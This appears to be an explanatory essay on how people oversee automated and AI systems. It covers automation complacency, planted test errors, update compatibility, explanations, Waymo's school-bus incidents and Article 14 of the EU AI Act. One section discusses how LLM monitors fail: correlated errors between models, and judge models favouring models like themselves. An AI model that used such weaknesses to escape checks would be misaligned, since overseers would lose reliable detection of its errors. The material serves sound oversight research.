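People watch a machine less closely when it always seems reliable. Designers can counter this by letting its reliability vary or by adding harmless fake errors for the supervisor to find.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether varying an automatic system's reliability affects how well people catch its misses. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine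 were much worse at catching its misses than the others. Overall, they caught about a third of the misses, compared with about four fifths for the others.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very well whether or not the routine varied. When they had other tasks, they had apparently given their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more, as the pilots of flight 1951 did with their checklist. But removing the other tasks won't work everywhere, because this routine failed far more often than an airliner or a test car does. Rafaela Vasquez had little to do in the Uber car except watch the road, and her phone still distracted her.

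Making a real machine less reliable from time to time would do more harm than good. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. It is safer to keep the machine's reliability as it is and insert fake errors where they can do no harm.

Most airports similarly insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them, because real weapons are rare and people are bad at finding rare things. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures for tools, the searchers missed 7% of the tools if half of the pictures contained one, but 30% if only one picture in 100 did. At airports, a screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the image was false. The system also records how many of the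 false images each screener finds.

Weapons that appear at a rate of 1% to 4% are still rare enough for people to miss many of them, so the feedback and the records may be more valuable than the extra practice. Most supervisors never learn their correction rate. If a hospital planted 200 wrong machine results in a reading exercise and its doctors caught 120, it would know their correction rate on such errors was about 60%, give or take seven percentage points.

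Planting many more false weapons would also lead to more false alarms. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes a study in which searchers raised more of them when 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. Planting errors works only where someone can withdraw them before they do damage, which rules out a car on a motorway. Designers can also plant only the errors they have thought of, and nobody at Uber would have planted one in which the system discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her label.

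### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A supervisor who reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's can compare the two. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, committees corrected far more of Sonnet's errors when they worked without its suggestions. But those committees never had to decide whether to change their minds, whereas a supervisor who judges first usually sees the machine's answer afterwards and can still defer to it.

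Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to end up agreeing with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which helps them resist the AI's errors but also makes them more likely to reject its correct findings.

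The balance depends on how often the machine is wrong. If judging first raises the correction rate by 20 percentage points for the machine that makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the supervisor catches 40 more errors. But the machine is right in the other 9,800 cases, so the gain disappears if the rate of false overrides rises by only about 0.4 points. For a machine that errs on a third of cases, as Sonnet did in that experiment, the rate would have to rise by about 10 points.

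People also dislike the extra work. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people rated the most effective ones worst. Employers who pay for a machine to save time may also object to having the supervisor decide first, since that means doing the whole task again. The radiologists in Germany who sorted their cases by the software's "normal" label got around the intended order. Drivers and pilots can't decide first at all, because the machine acts continuously.

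### Limits that people can learn

Supervisors who know where a machine fails can check only those cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied what makes an AI's failures easier to learn. Participants inspected objects on an imaginary production line while an AI recommended whether each was defective. They could accept the recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and accepting a wrong recommendation cost several times what accepting a right one earned. The AI's errors followed a hidden rule based on features such as shape and colour. People did better when the rule involved fewer features and when the AI failed consistently on objects that matched it.

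BlueCruise's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed. Ford could have explained this limit in one sentence, but left it out of the manual.

Software updates can make a learned rule useless. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI partway through with a more accurate version that failed on different objects. The people and the AI together then did worse, because people kept trusting it in places where the old version had been reliable. The researchers propose measuring an update's *compatibility*:

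compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

Suppose a machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and an update fixes 130 of them but introduces 80 new ones. The machine now makes 150 errors, and it still gets right 9,720 of the 9,800 cases it got right before, a compatibility of 99.2%. But a supervisor who had learned to catch all 200 of the old errors would now miss the 80 new ones, so more errors would go uncaught despite the lower error count and high compatibility.

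Developers can train a new version of a model with an extra penalty for failing on cases that the old one got right. This reduces accuracy somewhat, because the training no longer aims only for correct answers. It is also unclear whether the approach can work for language models, whose failures rarely follow a rule that anyone can state. On Humanity's First Exam, models often failed one prompt but passed three others that tested the same skill.

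A designer can both use this measure and vary the machine's reliability by keeping the kinds of error the same but making the timing of planted errors unpredictable.

### Confidence and explanations

A machine that reports its confidence could direct the supervisor to the cases most worth checking, and one that gives reasons could let the supervisor find flaws in them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants received automated advice with either a medium or a high level of supporting information. They accepted correct advice 94% of the time with the high level and 88% with the medium level, but there was no significant difference in how often they rejected wrong advice.

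Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right, but did not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. They suggest that people may have had too little knowledge that the model lacked. Even when low confidence flags a doubtful answer, a supervisor needs to know a better one to correct it.

Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

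Explanations may do better where checking them is easier than redoing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made wrong answers easier to spot. When the explanation is a path drawn through the maze, people can follow it and see if it hits a wall. A lawyer could use a link to a court decision to discover in seconds that the case does not exist, but could not do so from a paragraph of fluent legal argument. The explanations in the microeconomics answers that Akimitsu collected were also hard to check, because they looked as complete when they were wrong as when they were right.

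### A second machine

If people can't check every answer, a second machine can compare its own answers with the first machine's and flag the differences. This catches an error only when the second machine doesn't make the same one. Suppose each machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If the errors are unrelated, both machines will be wrong in about four of the same cases, and the comparison will expose about 196 of the first machine's errors. If they give the same wrong answer in 150 cases, it will expose only 50. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, which number about 392 in the first case and 100 in the second. A less independent checker can easily look better because it creates less work, even though it catches fewer errors.

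Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They modified error consistency (κ), which counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. Their measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer:

- Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.
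- Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options.
- CAPA is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same form as κ.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and fail on exactly the same questions. Their κ is 1, even if they choose their wrong answers independently and so pick the same wrong answer only a third of the time. CAPA in that case is about 0.62. The lower figure is more useful here because a supervisor who compares the two models would notice where their answers differ.

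Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A different internal design did not seem to be enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. Vendrow and colleagues showed that many of the apparent errors that remain on popular tests come from bad questions. If a question's key is wrong and two strong models both answer correctly, they appear to share a mistake. The tests were also multiple-choice, and most of the models are now old. Still, the finding fits what Shi and colleagues saw with Sonnet and Gemini, newer models that also tended to fail on the same items.

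A second model can also be too generous to models like itself. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for accuracy. A company that wants one machine to check another should therefore measure how much their errors overlap, rather than assume that models from different developers err independently.

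### How much to automate

A machine can gather information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. The further it goes through these steps, the higher its *degree of automation*. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that a higher degree improved performance and reduced people's workload while the machine was working. When the machine failed, people with more automation did worse and knew less about what was happening. Researchers nicknamed this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These losses in performance and awareness were greatest when the machine went beyond interpreting information to choosing the action.

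The result suggests giving people information and leaving the decision to them, but only if failures matter enough. If a higher degree of automation gains an amount *a* on each ordinary case, loses *b* on each failure, and failures are a share *p* of cases, it is worth having when

(1 − p)a > pb.

If automation fails once in 10,000 cases, less automation is better only when the loss from a failure is more than about 10,000 times the gain from an ordinary case. A fatal crash could easily exceed that, but a misfiled invoice would not.

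Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubt that the trade-off exists in real work. Much of the evidence for it comes from simple laboratory tasks, and they did not find the effect among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what operators do when the automation itself fails. This objection is serious because the predicted harm appears only during such failures. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that skilled crews, with procedures and colleagues to help them, may recover better than a student alone at a screen. The flight 1951 crew had such help too, so training and teamwork are not always enough.

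### A Waymo car that asked for help

A machine could also work alone and ask a person for help when it is unsure. The person would not have to watch for hours, because the machine's question would alert them. Waymo's driverless taxis do this through remote assistance, in which a worker elsewhere gives the car information or advice without driving it.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with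 active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car was doing the right thing until the worker answered no to its question. The case is therefore closer to a false override than to a missed machine error. It shows that asking a person can add a mistake as well as prevent one. Why the worker said no is still unexplained. The behavior of the five other drivers is weak evidence of how hard the signals were to see, since some may have seen them and driven on anyway.

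A safer design would treat the two possible answers differently, because a car that waits unnecessarily for a bus loses only a little time, while passing a bus that is loading may mean hitting a child. A second worker could be required to confirm a "No", or the car could keep waiting as long as its own sensors detected a stop arm, though it would then sometimes block traffic for no reason.

Having a machine refer uncertain cases to a person does not prevent the errors it makes with high confidence. If it refers half of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, and people answer 90% of those correctly, referral removes 45% of its errors. Waymo's earlier school bus failures may have been high-confidence errors of this kind.

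#### The earlier incidents and the recall

In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October, noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

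In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a stopped bus, the software could classify the car as impeding the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had caused no such trouble until an update, released in August and widely installed in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Bansal and colleagues described this danger, in which an update introduces errors where people had learned to expect none.

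Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than people's. By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

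NHTSA and the NTSB both still had open investigations in November 2026. On 6 November NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause for the January incident, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

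People who were not supervising any single car did the most to expose the pattern. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and Waymo's engineers found the faulty courtesy rule by analysing a rise in these events. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, meaning that people study many outputs and change the system instead of correcting one output in real time. It can find errors that a remote worker answering a yes-or-no question cannot see, but only after some of them have happened.

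### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
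- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

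The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws, so Article 14 would not directly govern BlueCruise or a 737. It is more likely to apply to mammogram software.

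Several of the measures match the list fairly well. Stable, published limits help people understand what a system can't do, and confidence scores can help them interpret its output. Less automation leaves them a real decision to make. A second machine can support human oversight but can't replace it, because the Act requires overseers to be people.

A provider could adopt all of these measures and still have supervisors who miss most of the machine's errors. Article 14 lists what supervisors must be able to do but sets no minimum correction rate. Its requirement that they stay aware of automation bias is especially weak if the provider meets it with a warning in a manual, since even training made no significant difference in the research Dekker cited. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A provider could get direct evidence of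 this by mixing planted errors with correct outputs, then counting how many errors its supervisors catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. The test could also show that nobody can do the job in the time allowed, in which case adding a stop button would fit the wording of the Act better than its purpose.
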